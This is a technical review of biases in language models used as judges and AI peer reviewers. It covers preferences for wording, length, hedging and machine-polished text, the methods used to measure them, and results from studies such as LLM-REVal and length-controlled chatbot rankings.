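# Preferences for Wording and Aversion to Critical Content in Language Models Used as Evaluators

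## How language models judge text, and when a preference is a bias

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that scores a text or chooses the better of two. Developers use LLM judges to compare chatbots and train new ones, and scientific conferences have begun to use them on research papers. Researchers suspect that these judges prefer certain kinds of wording regardless of content, and that they are averse to critical content, meaning they give lower marks to texts whose subject or tone is negative. The evidence for the wording preference is much stronger because experimenters can reword a text without changing its content, but they cannot change what a paper is about without writing a different paper.

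### Scoring, comparing and reviewing

*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes all such judging as one operation. The user combines the text with a context, usually a prompt with instructions and criteria, and the model generates an evaluation from both. The evaluation may be a number, a choice, a label or a sentence. Bias can enter because nothing in this procedure forces the evaluation to depend only on the criteria.

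In the simplest method, the judge receives one text and returns a score, often from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 10. In the main alternative, the judge receives a question with two answers and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. Direct comparison can pick up small differences that separate scores miss, but the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of chatbots being compared, from 45 pairs for ten chatbots to 4,950 for a hundred. The two methods can also give conflicting results. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs-as-Judges*, point out that a judge may score one answer 5 and another 4, then choose the lower-scoring answer in a direct comparison.

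A reward model judges text during the training of another model. People mark which of two outputs they prefer, and developers train the reward model to predict those choices. The reward model then scores outputs from the model in training, and the training procedure shifts that model's writing towards whatever scores well. General-purpose LLM judges can also supply these scores. When a judge compares finished chatbots, its bias distorts the ranking. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Inside the Unfair Judge* that the bias of a judge used in training can pass into the new model.

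An AI reviewer is an LLM judge that writes comments on research papers and usually scores them. A typical one, set up by Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) in *Style over Substance?*, lists a paper's strengths, weaknesses and possible improvements, scores soundness, significance, evidence and clarity from 1 to 4, and gives an overall rating from 1 to 10. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) asked language models for either a rating alone or a written review followed by a rating. Some systems give no score. Organisers of the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) attached an AI review to every paper in full review, but these reviews contained neither scores nor recommendations (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*). A bias in these reviews could therefore have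 an effect only by influencing the people who read the comments.

People use language models as evaluators mostly because they are cheap and fast. Human evaluation is slow and expensive, and older automatic measures, which count the words a text shares with a reference answer, work poorly when many different answers would be good. The AAAI conference received more than 30,000 submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before. Its language model system reviewed 22,977 papers in less than a day, for under a dollar each. Leysen and colleagues paid about 5.8 cents per review at October 2026 list prices, though for a much simpler procedure.

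Quality is now another reason to use language models as reviewers. In the AAAI survey, respondents rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, including the detection of technical errors. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) compared AI reviews with reviews by well-paid human experts and found the AI reviews better on every measure they could construct. A review can be useful in this sense and still come with a biased score, since a survey of readers does not test how wording affects the score.

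### Early findings

The first systematic study of LLM judges, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), examined three biases. To test for position bias, the researchers gave judges two similar answers and then swapped their order. GPT-4 reached the same result both times in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in 24%. To test for verbosity bias, they took 23 answers containing a numbered list and inserted a rephrased copy of the list that added no information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 rated the padded answer as better 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. The third bias was self-enhancement, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers, which later work usually calls self-preference. GPT-4's answers had a 10% higher win rate under GPT-4 than under human judges, and Claude-v1's had a 25% higher one under Claude-v1, but GPT-3.5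 did not favour itself. Zheng and colleagues concluded that their data could not establish whether the models had this bias. They still recommended using LLM judges, because GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of non-tied votes, while the experts agreed with one another on 81%. Those models are long obsolete, and *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 newer judges. It found almost no correlation between an answer's extra length and the verdict (below 0.011 for every judge). Position bias had fallen close to zero in some judges but not in all. It ranged from 0.002 to 0.192, on a scale where 0 means that order has no effect and 0.5 means that order decides everything.

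### A definition of bias

A judge has to prefer some texts to others, so a preference is not in itself a fault. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) gives a common definition of bias as the tendency of judgments to differ when the instructions or responses are modified "in a bias-related manner". This is nearly circular because it doesn't specify which modifications are bias-related. Xu and colleagues give a more exact definition, in which a judge is unbiased if edits that preserve a text's factual content and logical structure don't change the judge's expected score.

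What this still lacks is the criteria, which Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, supply. Write x for the text, c for the stated criteria and J(x, c) for the judge's score. An edit T is neutral for c if the correct score for the edited text T(x) equals the correct score for x. Put together, the two accounts give this condition for an unbiased judge:

E[J(T(x), c)] = E[J(x, c)] for every edit T that is neutral for c.

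A judge has a bias when its score changes with a feature that the stated criteria do not count, while everything they do count stays fixed. The E stands for an average over repeated runs, which is needed because a judge may score the same text differently each time. That variation is noise, and bias is the shift that remains after averaging. A consistent judge can still be biased. A judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly consistent, and Norman and colleagues found very high repeatability and strong position bias in two judges in actual use, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

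The idea comes from educational testing. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) traces it to the psychologist Samuel Messick, who used the term "construct-irrelevant variance" for score differences caused by something other than the attribute being tested (the construct).

Whether a preference for clearer wording is a bias depends on what the judge is asked to assess. Clarity is one of the four criteria on Macharla Vasu and colleagues' form, so an AI reviewer should give a clearer version of the same paper a higher clarity score. If the soundness score also rises, that is bias, because the rewording has not changed the evidence. The overall rating is harder to interpret because clarity may legitimately count toward it, and a form may not specify how much. A judge that only has to decide whether an answer is true should ignore clarity and accept a correct date even if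 the sentence containing it is muddled.

Whether a scoring system should ignore spelling depends on what the test measures. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, studied an LLM-based system that scores short written answers about how candidates would handle a problem, in a situational judgment test. They treated spelling errors, padding and sophisticated writing as irrelevant, and found that these had little effect on the system's scores. Ignoring spelling would be a defect in an exam of written English.

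A good judge must also do more than avoid bias, since one that gave every text a 7 would satisfy the equation above. Chen and colleagues therefore also require the verdict to change when an edit alters something the criteria count. They tested how well seven judges could tell whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. On average, the verdict stayed the same for 94.5% of the neutral edits but changed for only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it.

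### Three hard cases

**A hedge that reports real uncertainty.** A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens commitment to a claim, such as "may" or "appears to". Suppose an author's data leave room for doubt, so the author writes that a filter may reduce noise. Deleting "may" produces a claim that the data do not support. If the criteria include soundness, the edited version should score lower. A judge that raises the score has made a mistake, but it is not bias as defined above, because the edit changed the content.

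Chen and colleagues first listed added hedges among their neutral edits, but later dropped them because a hedge changes how strongly the author commits to the claim. Their human annotators mostly agreed. For 48 of 58 sentences with a hedge removed, the majority judged that the new version claimed more than the evidence allowed.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues treat expressed confidence as something that can vary while a claim's scope and evidence stay the same. In one of their examples, a framework that "perturbs" a paper becomes one "intended to perturb" it. The hedge expresses no doubt about any finding, so a lower score for it would be bias. The validity of a test of hedging therefore depends on checking that the hedges carry no information. Prompting for a rewrite with unchanged content does not guarantee this.

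If a judge is asked to score only correctness, a hedge should not affect the score, even if it is informative. "I think it is Canberra" and "It is Canberra" give the same right answer. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) reported that all the judges it covered, including GPT-4o, marked down hedged answers, which is a bias when the criterion is correctness. A user who wants to know how far to trust an answer might reasonably ask for criteria that reward honest doubt.

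When a longer answer is also more complete, preferring it may be proper. One widely used scoring prompt, which Gu and colleagues reproduce, includes "level of details" among its criteria. A finding that judges tend to choose longer answers is therefore little evidence of bias unless the study separates length from information, as Zheng and colleagues did with their repeated lists.

Length is hard to separate from content. Chen and colleagues tried to lengthen sentences without changing their claims, but their first attempts inserted phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something new. A filter removed most of these, but the annotators still disagreed about added descriptions, as when "aerosols" becomes "aerosols, the artificially designed particles". One of the three annotators usually treated the longer version as a different claim, and the other two almost never did. Chen and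 colleagues excluded both kinds of lengthening from their results. Pure repetition is therefore a safe way to test for length bias, but elaboration may change the claim being judged.

Suppose an AI reviewer gives a low score to a paper that describes a model's failures and proposes no method. This is a limitation-oriented paper, meaning that its main contribution is to expose a failure, risk, bias or limit. The reviewer may be responding to the critical subject, the missing method, or weak experiments, and rewording the paper cannot show which.

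Whether a deduction is a bias depends partly on the venue's criteria. If a venue says it wants new methods, a reviewer can legitimately deduct marks from a paper that lacks one. The form that Leysen and colleagues used, based on that of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), has a score for "contribution", and a careful demonstration that a popular technique fails is surely a contribution. A reviewer that deducts marks there simply because the paper offers no new method has added its own criterion. But that would be a preference for methods, and it would lower the scores of a neutral survey or a new dataset just as much. To show an aversion to critical subjects, a researcher has to compare the paper with equally sound papers that also lack a new method but have nothing critical to report.

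Researchers usually treat papers with equal human scores as equally sound, but human scores are an imperfect measure. An AI reviewer could match them exactly and still be biased if human reviewers also undervalue papers about failures. If human reviewers overvalue such papers, a lower AI score could be fairer.

### What "aversion to critical content" can mean

An evaluator shows a preference for wording when its score for a text changes after a rewrite that keeps the text's claims, evidence and scope and alters only features the criteria do not count. "Aversion to critical content" can mean three separate claims. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reported the two suspected faults together, but addressed only one of these three claims, that papers on limitation-oriented topics such as risk and fairness receive lower scores.

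That claim concerns critical subjects. The suspicion is that language models give a paper a lower score for documenting a serious failure, even when its prose is flat or cheerful.

A judge shows sentiment bias when it gives a text a lower score because the writing sounds gloomy or hostile, even though the subject and the facts are the same. Tone is part of the wording, so experimenters can edit it directly, and Xu and colleagues include sentiment among the seven biases they test. Evidence of a bias against a tone does not show a bias against a subject. For example, a judge might mark down an angry answer about holiday bookings but not a sober paper on discrimination in lending.

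Leniency, finally, is a judge's tendency to score too high or approve faulty work, whatever the text is about. It is distinct from the other two, though people sometimes assume that a model that avoids giving criticism must also rate critical text lower. A lenient reviewer would give high scores to papers about failures along with everything else, and a strict one may be equally strict with all papers. On the same 150 ICLR submissions, Leysen and colleagues recorded an average rating of 8.08 out of 10 from Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.95 from Claude Haiku 5.5, but this gap doesn't show whether either model treats critical papers worse than the rest.

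## How a judge's response to wording is measured

To show that a judge rewards a certain kind of wording, researchers have to separate the effect of the wording from the merit of the texts that contain it. Careful authors may write more clearly and also run better experiments, and then a judge that looked only at the experiments would still give clear papers higher scores. Researchers use four designs to deal with this problem. From weakest to strongest, they are correlation, comparison with human experts, matched controls and content-preserving rewrites. A simple model helps to show what each can establish:

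score = merit + b × feature + noise

Merit is the score that a text deserves under the stated criteria. A surface feature is a property of wording or layout, such as length, that can change while the content stays the same. The number b is the amount the judge adds to its score for each unit of the feature. It is zero for a judge with no bias towards that feature.

### Correlation with scores

The cheapest study takes a collection of scored texts and checks whether those with more of the feature score higher. A straight line fitted to a large collection has this slope:

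slope = b + cov(merit, feature) / var(feature)

Here cov is the covariance, which measures how much two quantities vary together, and var is the variance of the feature. The fraction is how much merit rises with each unit of the feature. Unless this fraction is zero, the slope misestimates b.

The error can be large. Suppose clearly written papers deserve an average score of 6 and other papers a 5. A judge that ignores clarity (b = 0) will still score the clear papers one point higher on average. If the judge adds half a point for clarity, the gap is 1.5 points, three times the true effect. The error can also hide a bias. If long answers deserved half a point less than short ones and the judge added half a point for length, the two groups would have equal average scores.

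Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the error in *RATE*, using a case where they knew the right answer. They added typing errors only to film reviews that began with a vowel. A review's first letter should not affect a reward model's score, but typing errors do lower it. As the errors became more frequent, a plain comparison of average scores showed a growing penalty for starting with a vowel. On widely used reward models, plain comparisons gave much larger effects for length than the researchers' own method, which relies on rewriting. They concluded that the "length bias" others had found in reward models may be mostly an artefact of correlation.

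More elaborate correlational studies have the same weakness. Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *From Calculation to Adjudication*, gave judges two answers to a mathematics problem and asked whether both, one or neither was correct. They trained simple classifiers to predict the verdicts without doing any mathematics. Classifiers that used only sequences of parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) predicted 69% to 73% of the verdicts of four judges, and those that used word frequencies predicted 71% to 76%. But these judges answered "both correct" in 50% to 55% of cases, so always guessing that verdict would be right about half the time. The classifiers improved on that by 15 to 26 percentage points.

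This result is not enough to support Stephan and colleagues' interpretation that the judges largely disregard the reasoning. Easy problems probably produce solutions with a recognisable vocabulary, and most of those solutions are correct, so wording could predict a verdict without influencing it. Each problem also appeared in up to 36 pairings of models, and the researchers divided judgments, not explicitly problems, between training and testing. The classifiers may therefore have partly learned which problems were easy.

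Their study has a more suggestive result from pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. On competition problems where Qwen 2.5 14B was right and the much weaker Gemma 2 2B was wrong, the judge Llama 3.1 70B identified the correct answer in 94.6% of 1,655 judgments. On school-level problems where Gemma was right and Qwen was wrong, it did so in only 15% of 20 judgments. Stephan and colleagues suspect that stronger models write more convincingly. But stronger models may also make subtler mistakes, which could mislead a judge regardless of style.

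### Comparison with human experts

A researcher can compute the same correlation for human experts who scored the same texts. If the judge and the experts recognise merit equally well, the fraction in the slope formula is the same for both, so subtracting the experts' slope from the judge's leaves the judge's b minus the experts' b. Macharla Vasu and colleagues note that Kousha and Thelwall (2026) made such a comparison and found that, in many fields, length and linguistic complexity correlate more strongly with ChatGPT's evaluations than with experts'.

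Merit that both the judge and the experts can detect can't easily explain a difference of this kind, but the difference doesn't show which of them is biased. If tired experts mark down long papers, an unbiased judge will appear to favour length. The same happens if the judge detects some merit that the experts miss and that is more common in longer papers.

Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Your Judge?*, turned the comparison into a detection problem. Their program receives a group of texts with their scores, but no written comments, and decides whether a person or a language model gave the scores. It uses the scores themselves, measured features of the texts (length, variety of vocabulary, readability, sentence structure and hedging) and another model's ratings of style, wording and format. The researchers report F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that counts both misses and false alarms.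 With groups of four judgments, the program's three versions reached these figures:

| Judgments | F1 of the detection program | F1 of RoBERTa, a small language model, from scores alone |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2: several ratings per chatbot answer | 99.5–99.8 | 98.1 |
| NeurIPS: several ratings per conference paper | 97.0–98.7 | 96.2 |
| ANTIQUE: rankings of documents | 82.6–85.4 | 30.0 |
| HelpSteer3: one preference per pair of answers | 68.1–74.0 | 50.9 |

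The near-perfect results are weak evidence about wording, because the scores alone are almost enough to tell human judgments from machine ones. People and models evidently combine their ratings in different ways, for instance in how closely soundness and novelty move together. With only one of the five NeurIPS ratings, F1 fell from 97.2 to 72.3. The features of the text matter more where each judgment is a single number. With groups of 16 judgments, removing the measured text features lowered F1 by 5.3%, and removing both these features and the other model's ratings lowered it by 12.3%. Machine scores therefore relate to surface features differently from human scores, but the difference varies between models, and F1 on HelpSteer2 dropped as low as 66.9 when the scores came from a mixture of judges.

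### Matched controls and length-controlled rankings

A matched control is a comparison text chosen to match the studied text in some respect, such as the score human reviewers gave it. If two groups of papers have the same human scores and the judge still scores one group lower, differences in merit that the reviewers noticed cannot explain the gap, but unmatched differences, such as topic or type of contribution, could still explain it.

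Matching on an imprecise measure also leaves a less obvious error. In another constructed example, papers on one subject deserve a 5 on average and papers on another subject a 6, and half of the variation in human scores within each subject is due to chance. Among papers that received a 6, those from the stronger group deserve a 6 on average, but those from the weaker group deserve only 5.5, because they were probably lucky. An unbiased judge that gave every paper the score it deserved would therefore score the two matched groups half a point apart. This error can matter in studies of critical papers, because those studies have to rely on matching.

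Where good matches are scarce, researchers can adjust for a feature statistically. Most chatbot rankings rest on comparisons between two answers, so the model takes a pairwise form:

log-odds that A beats B = (quality of A − quality of B) + g × (feature of A − feature of B)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that A wins and the probability that it loses. The number g has the same role as b. If two answers are equally good and the feature term is 0.5, A wins about 62% of the time instead of 50%. To produce a length-controlled ranking, researchers estimate the qualities and g from many comparisons, then set the difference in length to zero and calculate how often each chatbot would win.

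Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, applied this adjustment for length to AlpacaEval, a test in which a GPT-4 judge compares a chatbot's answers to 805 requests with those of a fixed baseline. They added a term for the difficulty of each request and made each further increase in the length difference count for less. Without the adjustment, one GPT-4 version won 22.9% of comparisons when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be detailed. With it, the win rate ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%.

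Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on answers from two anonymous chatbots, adopted a similar adjustment in August 2024. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang describe the four features it uses: length and the numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists. They divide the difference between the two answers' lengths by their combined length, which gives about 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 words and 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 words. Length had by far the largest effect. Since the voters are people, g here measures a human taste for length, not a bias in an LLM judge. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a similar ranking that also adjusts for loading time.

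Adjusting for length still relies on correlation, so it can mislead if longer answers are also better in ways that weren't measured. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang give the example of a step-by-step explanation, which makes an answer both longer and better. The method also needs long and short answers from every chatbot, and *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this. If a chatbot always writes at length, the method has to extrapolate how its short answers would have done.

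Extrapolation can also make the figure easy to manipulate. Dubois and colleagues cut most of a model's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and close to them in length. The model's plain win rate was 3.7%, but its length-adjusted win rate rose to 25.9% because the regression attributed the losses to shortness. Restricting the length term lowered the adjusted rate to 12.2%.

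The adjusted figure can also differ widely from human opinion. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024), people preferred deliberately concise GPT-4 answers to the baseline's in 10.8% of cases. The judge's unadjusted win rate for the concise answers was 16.0%, and the length-controlled rate was 35.2%. The human and adjusted rates differ at least partly because people judged the short answers as they stood, while the adjusted rate estimates what would happen at equal length. When the researchers used a true matched control, comparing the concise answers with baseline answers of similar length, the concise answers' win rate was 28.4% with the judge and 29.6% with people.

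### Rewriting the same text

In a content-preserving rewrite, each text serves as its own control. The researcher produces two versions with the same claims, evidence and scope, and the judge scores each separately. Merit is then equal on both sides and drops out of the difference:

score of version 1 − score of version 2 = b × (difference in the feature) + noise

With rewriting, the researcher does not need to know what score the text deserves. Rewriting is therefore the strongest of the four designs for studying wording, as long as the rewrite changes only the intended feature.

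A language model usually does the rewriting, and it tends to make unrequested improvements. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o corrected typing errors while carrying out unrelated instructions. A reward model gave −7.6 to one error-filled film review that began with a vowel. When GPT-4o changed the opening, it also corrected the errors, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite would attribute the two-point difference to the initial vowel. Reber and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o rewrite the text again to restore the vowel. This second rewrite kept the corrected spelling and also scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gave an estimated vowel effect of zero.

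Comparing the score of a rewrite with the score of a second rewrite that reverses the requested change cancels the effect of unrequested changes if two assumptions hold. The rewriter must make the same kinds of unrequested change in both directions, and those changes must affect the score equally whether or not the feature is present. The first assumption fails if, for example, a model tightens sentences when it makes a text more confident but not when it adds hedges.

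Macharla Vasu and colleagues have a similar safeguard in their experiment on 504 conference papers because they compare two rewrites with each other. Claude Opus 5 wrote both the high-confidence and the low-confidence versions, so any general polish it adds should appear in both. However, the instructions for the two versions differ, and they may also change the writing in ways unrelated to confidence. The confident versions also have both fewer hedges and more boosters (words such as "clearly" that strengthen commitment to a claim), so the main comparison alone cannot separate their effects on the judge.

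### Ratios, flips and robustness rates

Suppose a judge scores two versions, A and B, of each of 500 papers. A scores higher on 120 papers, B scores higher on 60, and the two tie on the other 320. (These numbers are invented.) The preference ratio is the number of wins for A divided by the number of wins for B, ignoring ties, so here it is 120/60 = 2.

The sign test shows whether chance could explain the imbalance. If the judge had no preference, each of the 180 untied papers would be like the toss of a fair coin, and the difference between the two counts would have a standard deviation of √180, or about 13.4. The actual difference is 60:

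z = (120 − 60) / √(120 + 60) = 60 / √180 ≈ 4.5

Chance would produce a difference this large in either direction less than once in 100,000 experiments. With 12 wins against 6, the ratio would still be 2, but z would be only 1.4, which chance produces quite often. A ratio should therefore be reported with its counts. It also leaves out the ties, which are 64% of the papers here, and counts a win by a tenth of a point the same as a win by three points.

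A decision flip occurs when the two versions of a text fall on opposite sides of the acceptance threshold. If, in the constructed example, only version A passes for 30 papers and only version B passes for 10, the flip rates are 6% and 2%. Random variation alone would cause some flips in both directions, so the evidence of bias is the difference of four percentage points between the rates, not their 8% total. The number of flips also depends on the threshold. Macharla Vasu and colleagues set it at 4.5, where a judge whose scores average 8 will hardly ever produce a flip, even if it strongly prefers one version.

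For judges that give verdicts instead of scores, *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines a robustness rate, the share of verdicts that stay the same after an edit. It also defines a consistency rate, the share that stay the same when the judge sees the identical input again. The two must be compared because some verdicts change even without an edit. Adding an invented citation to an answer left 84.6% of GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts unchanged, but only 85.6% stayed the same without the edit, so the citation had little apparent effect. Lengthening an answer left more verdicts unchanged, 91.5%, but the consistency rate on those questions was 99.0%, so this edit had a real effect. The models are old, but the comparison is just as necessary for new ones.

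A robustness rate also doesn't show which way verdicts move, since a move towards the longer answer counts the same as a move away from it. A high rate isn't enough to make a judge good. Even the best of the seven judges that Chen and colleagues tested, Claude Haiku 4.5, missed 44% of the edits that should have changed its verdict.

### Checks on a rewrite

The most important check is whether the rewrite keeps the original's meaning. A common method turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures how similar the two lists are. Macharla Vasu and colleagues obtained scores of at least 0.997 out of 1 for every type of rewrite. Their low-confidence versions scored 0.998 even though they contained 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the originals. Because a ninefold increase in hedging barely affected the score, the score cannot show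 that the hedging left the claims intact.

AlignScore, a model that estimates whether one text is factually consistent with another, is more sensitive. It gave the low-confidence versions 0.895 and the other rewrites between 0.963 and 0.982. After the researchers deleted hedges and boosters from the texts, the low-confidence score rose to 0.935. They take this as evidence that AlignScore reacts to the hedges themselves while the content is intact. The rise is equally consistent with some hedges having weakened the claims, and 0.935 is still the lowest of the four scores. Averages can also hide changes in meaning, because between 57% and 80% of the aligned sentences were identical to the originals. A few altered conclusions in a long paper would hardly move the average, so people who know the subject still need to read a sample.

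Researchers must also confirm that the rewording changed the intended feature and left others alone. For confidence, they can count hedges and boosters. The high-confidence versions had 0.8 hedges and 3.2 boosters per 1,000 words, and the low-confidence versions had 13.6 hedges and 0.7 boosters, so most of the contrast with the originals comes from added hedges. A measure of vocabulary variety, which should have stayed the same, differed only slightly (60.8 and 62.9).

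If a rewrite produces no effect, the judge may be unbiased or the change may have been too weak to detect. To find out which, Macharla Vasu and colleagues told their AI reviewers to give substantial weight to linguistic style and repeated a comparison of native-like and non-native-like English on 126 papers. GPT-5.5's preference ratio for the native-like versions rose from 1.2 to 6.8. Four of the six reviewers showed a significant preference under this instruction, but Qwen3 VL and GLM4.7 did not, so the lack of an effect in the ordinary test is weaker evidence that those two are unbiased.

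The last check is to have the judge score the same text repeatedly. When models reviewed each of ten papers ten times, the standard deviation of their scores ranged from 0.48 points for GPT-5.5 to 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Two Gemini reviews of one unchanged paper would typically differ by more than a point, so a one-point gap between two versions of a single paper means little. Averaging over 504 papers reduces the standard error from this noise to about 0.08 points, which makes a gap of a few tenths detectable.

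*JudgeSense* (2026) applies the same principle to the wording of the request instead of the text. For each of 25 judges, it compares how often the judge agrees with itself when the request is reworded and when the request is unchanged. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, by 0.181 on the task with an ordered scale and by no more than 0.057 on the others.

Even a trivial shift in a judge's scores becomes statistically significant if enough texts are tested, while a serious shift can go undetected if there are too few. To call a judge robust, researchers therefore have to state in advance the largest shift they will treat as negligible. *Judging a Review by its Cover* (2026) tested measures of peer review quality by rewriting reviews without changing their content. Many of the measures gave the rewritten reviews systematically different scores, but which measures counted as sensitive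 or robust depended partly on the threshold chosen.

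## Preference for text written or polished by a language model

Several studies report that LLM judges score machine-written text above human text. The judges may favour a style that many language models share, or they may favour only text from themselves or their own model family, which is called self-preference. If a text is labelled with its author, the label may also affect the score, whatever the text is like. A simple comparison of human and machine texts can easily mix these effects.

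### A simulated conference

The main evidence about research papers comes from *LLM-REVal*, in which Li and colleagues simulated a conference with human and machine submissions.

The human submissions were 100 ICLR papers, ten on each of ten topics, such as hallucination, code generation and self-supervised learning. The researchers gave keywords from these papers to a research agent, a program that uses language models to carry out a long series of tasks. The agent searched the literature, generated ideas and kept the one it ranked highest. It then planned experiments, predicted their results and wrote the paper section by section in the ICLR template. It never ran the experiments, because the researchers judged that running them would take too long and that the models could not code well enough. The agent used DeepSeek-R1 to generate ideas and DeepSeek-V3 to write the text.

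A second program, the review agent, took each paper through five stages:

1. Three simulated reviewers scored the paper from 1 to 10.
2. Simulated authors replied to the reviews.
3. The reviewers updated their reviews and scores.
4. A simulated area chair, the person who weighs the reviews at a real conference, wrote a summary and gave a score.
5. The program averaged all seven scores and accepted the paper if the average was at least 6.

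One language model played all the roles. Rejected papers went on to further rounds of revision and review.

Li and colleagues first tested the review agent on 100 human submissions to ICLR 2025. Half were accepted papers with human scores from 6 to 9, and half were rejected papers with scores from 1 to 4. The agent's decisions matched the real ones in 73.7% of cases, and its scores correlated with the human scores at 0.50. These figures probably overstate the agent's agreement with human reviewers, since the sample left out papers with middling scores, which are the hardest to decide.

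With DeepSeek-R1 as the reviewer, the machine papers averaged 6.21 and the human papers 5.94. When the researchers paired papers with the same keywords, the machine paper scored higher in 66% of pairs and the human paper in 26%. With 100 pairs, the sign test gives a z of about 4.2, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The reviewer accepted 78% of the machine papers and 49% of the human ones. The small gap in average scores produced this 29-percentage-point difference in acceptance because the threshold of 6 fell between the two averages.

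Other reviewers showed the same tendency. On three of the ten topics, ChatGPT-4o scored the machine papers 0.18 points higher and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored them 0.35 points higher. All of these models are old, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Invented results and the human check

This gap doesn't show that the reviewers were rewarding style, because the machine papers also differed from the human ones in their ideas and results. Researchers who run experiments have to report whatever happens, including small gains and tests on which their method fails. The research agent could predict a steady improvement on every test, and a reviewer that ignored style might still give such a paper a higher score, since nothing in the text shows that the results are invented. Some of the human papers were also limitation-oriented, and these may have scored lower for separate reasons.

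Li and colleagues then had two human annotators judge each of the 15 pairs in which the machine paper had the largest scoring advantage. The machine papers in these pairs averaged 6.5, against 5.68 for the human papers. The annotators applied ICLR's standards without knowing who had written which paper. They preferred the human paper in 56.7% of judgments and the machine paper in 33.3%, and called the rest ties.

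With two judgments for each of 15 pairs, these percentages correspond to 17 votes for the human papers, 10 for the machine papers and 3 ties. If the annotators had no preference, a split at least as uneven as 17 to 10 would occur about one time in four. The check is therefore weak evidence that people prefer the human papers, but better evidence that they don't share the preference of the AI reviewer, which had favoured the machine paper in all 15 pairs.

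The choice of pairs exaggerates this disagreement. If a reviewer's scores contain errors, the pairs with the largest score gaps will tend to be those where the errors most favoured the machine paper. A random sample would probably have shown closer agreement between people and the AI reviewer.

The conditions of the check also differed from those of the AI review. The researchers removed figures and appendices from the human papers to avoid revealing the author, which probably made the human papers look worse. Six of the 13 annotators had never reviewed a paper, and three were co-authors of the study.

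### Polished human papers

The polishing experiment is the cleaner test of style because the ideas, experiments and results all came from people, so invented results can't explain a higher score. Li and colleagues had a language model rephrase human papers paragraph by paragraph while keeping the content. The average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94 once the model had polished 40% of the text. This gain of 0.25 points is almost as large as the original gap between machine and human papers. Polishing also moved most of the measured text features towards those of the machine papers.

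Li and colleagues don't report how many papers they polished or which model reviewed them, so the precision of the 0.25-point gain is unknown. The average before polishing was 5.69, lower than the 5.94 that the 100 human papers received in the main simulation, so the researchers either polished a lower-scoring selection or used a different reviewer. If they chose papers for their low scores, a second review of the unchanged papers would probably have raised the average too, because a low first score is partly bad luck.

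Even if polishing reliably raised ratings, the gain would not all be bias, because an overall rating may properly reward clearer writing. A model can also make unrequested changes when it polishes a text, as GPT-4o did in Reber and colleagues' experiment. A version polished by a human copy editor would be a useful control. If it gained as much as the machine-polished version, the reviewer would be rewarding well-edited prose rather than machine prose in particular.

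Leysen and colleagues cite two other studies with differing results. *AI–AI Bias* (2025), by Laurito and co-authors, found that language models prefer machine-written descriptions to human-written ones of the same items. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026), by Sharma, Joachims and Dean, examined real peer reviews. Reviews written with a language model's help appeared more lenient towards papers that also had such help, but this leniency disappeared once the researchers accounted for the papers' quality. A person was still involved in those reviews, so the result doesn't rule out a preference in fully automatic ones.

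### Self-preference

Self-preference might explain part of *LLM-REVal*'s result, since DeepSeek models both wrote and reviewed the machine-written papers. But it can't easily explain the whole result, because reviewer models from OpenAI and Google also gave those papers higher scores.

Self-preference is hard to measure because a strong model that often chooses its own answers may simply be choosing the better ones. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to control for quality. They collected answers from 20 models to 100 everyday requests and had two other models, GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, score every answer out of 10. They treated two answers as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25.

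Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good answers from the others. It saw each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. The measure of self-preference is a difference between two rates:

self-preference = P(judge picks its own answer in both orders) − P(judge picks a designated answer from another model in both orders)

The second rate is a baseline from pairs in which other models wrote both answers and one answer was designated in advance as the target.

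| Judge | Picks own answer | Baseline | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +0.307 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +0.226 |
| Grok-4-Fast | 37.3% | 33.7% | +0.035 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.8% | 10.5% | −0.097 |
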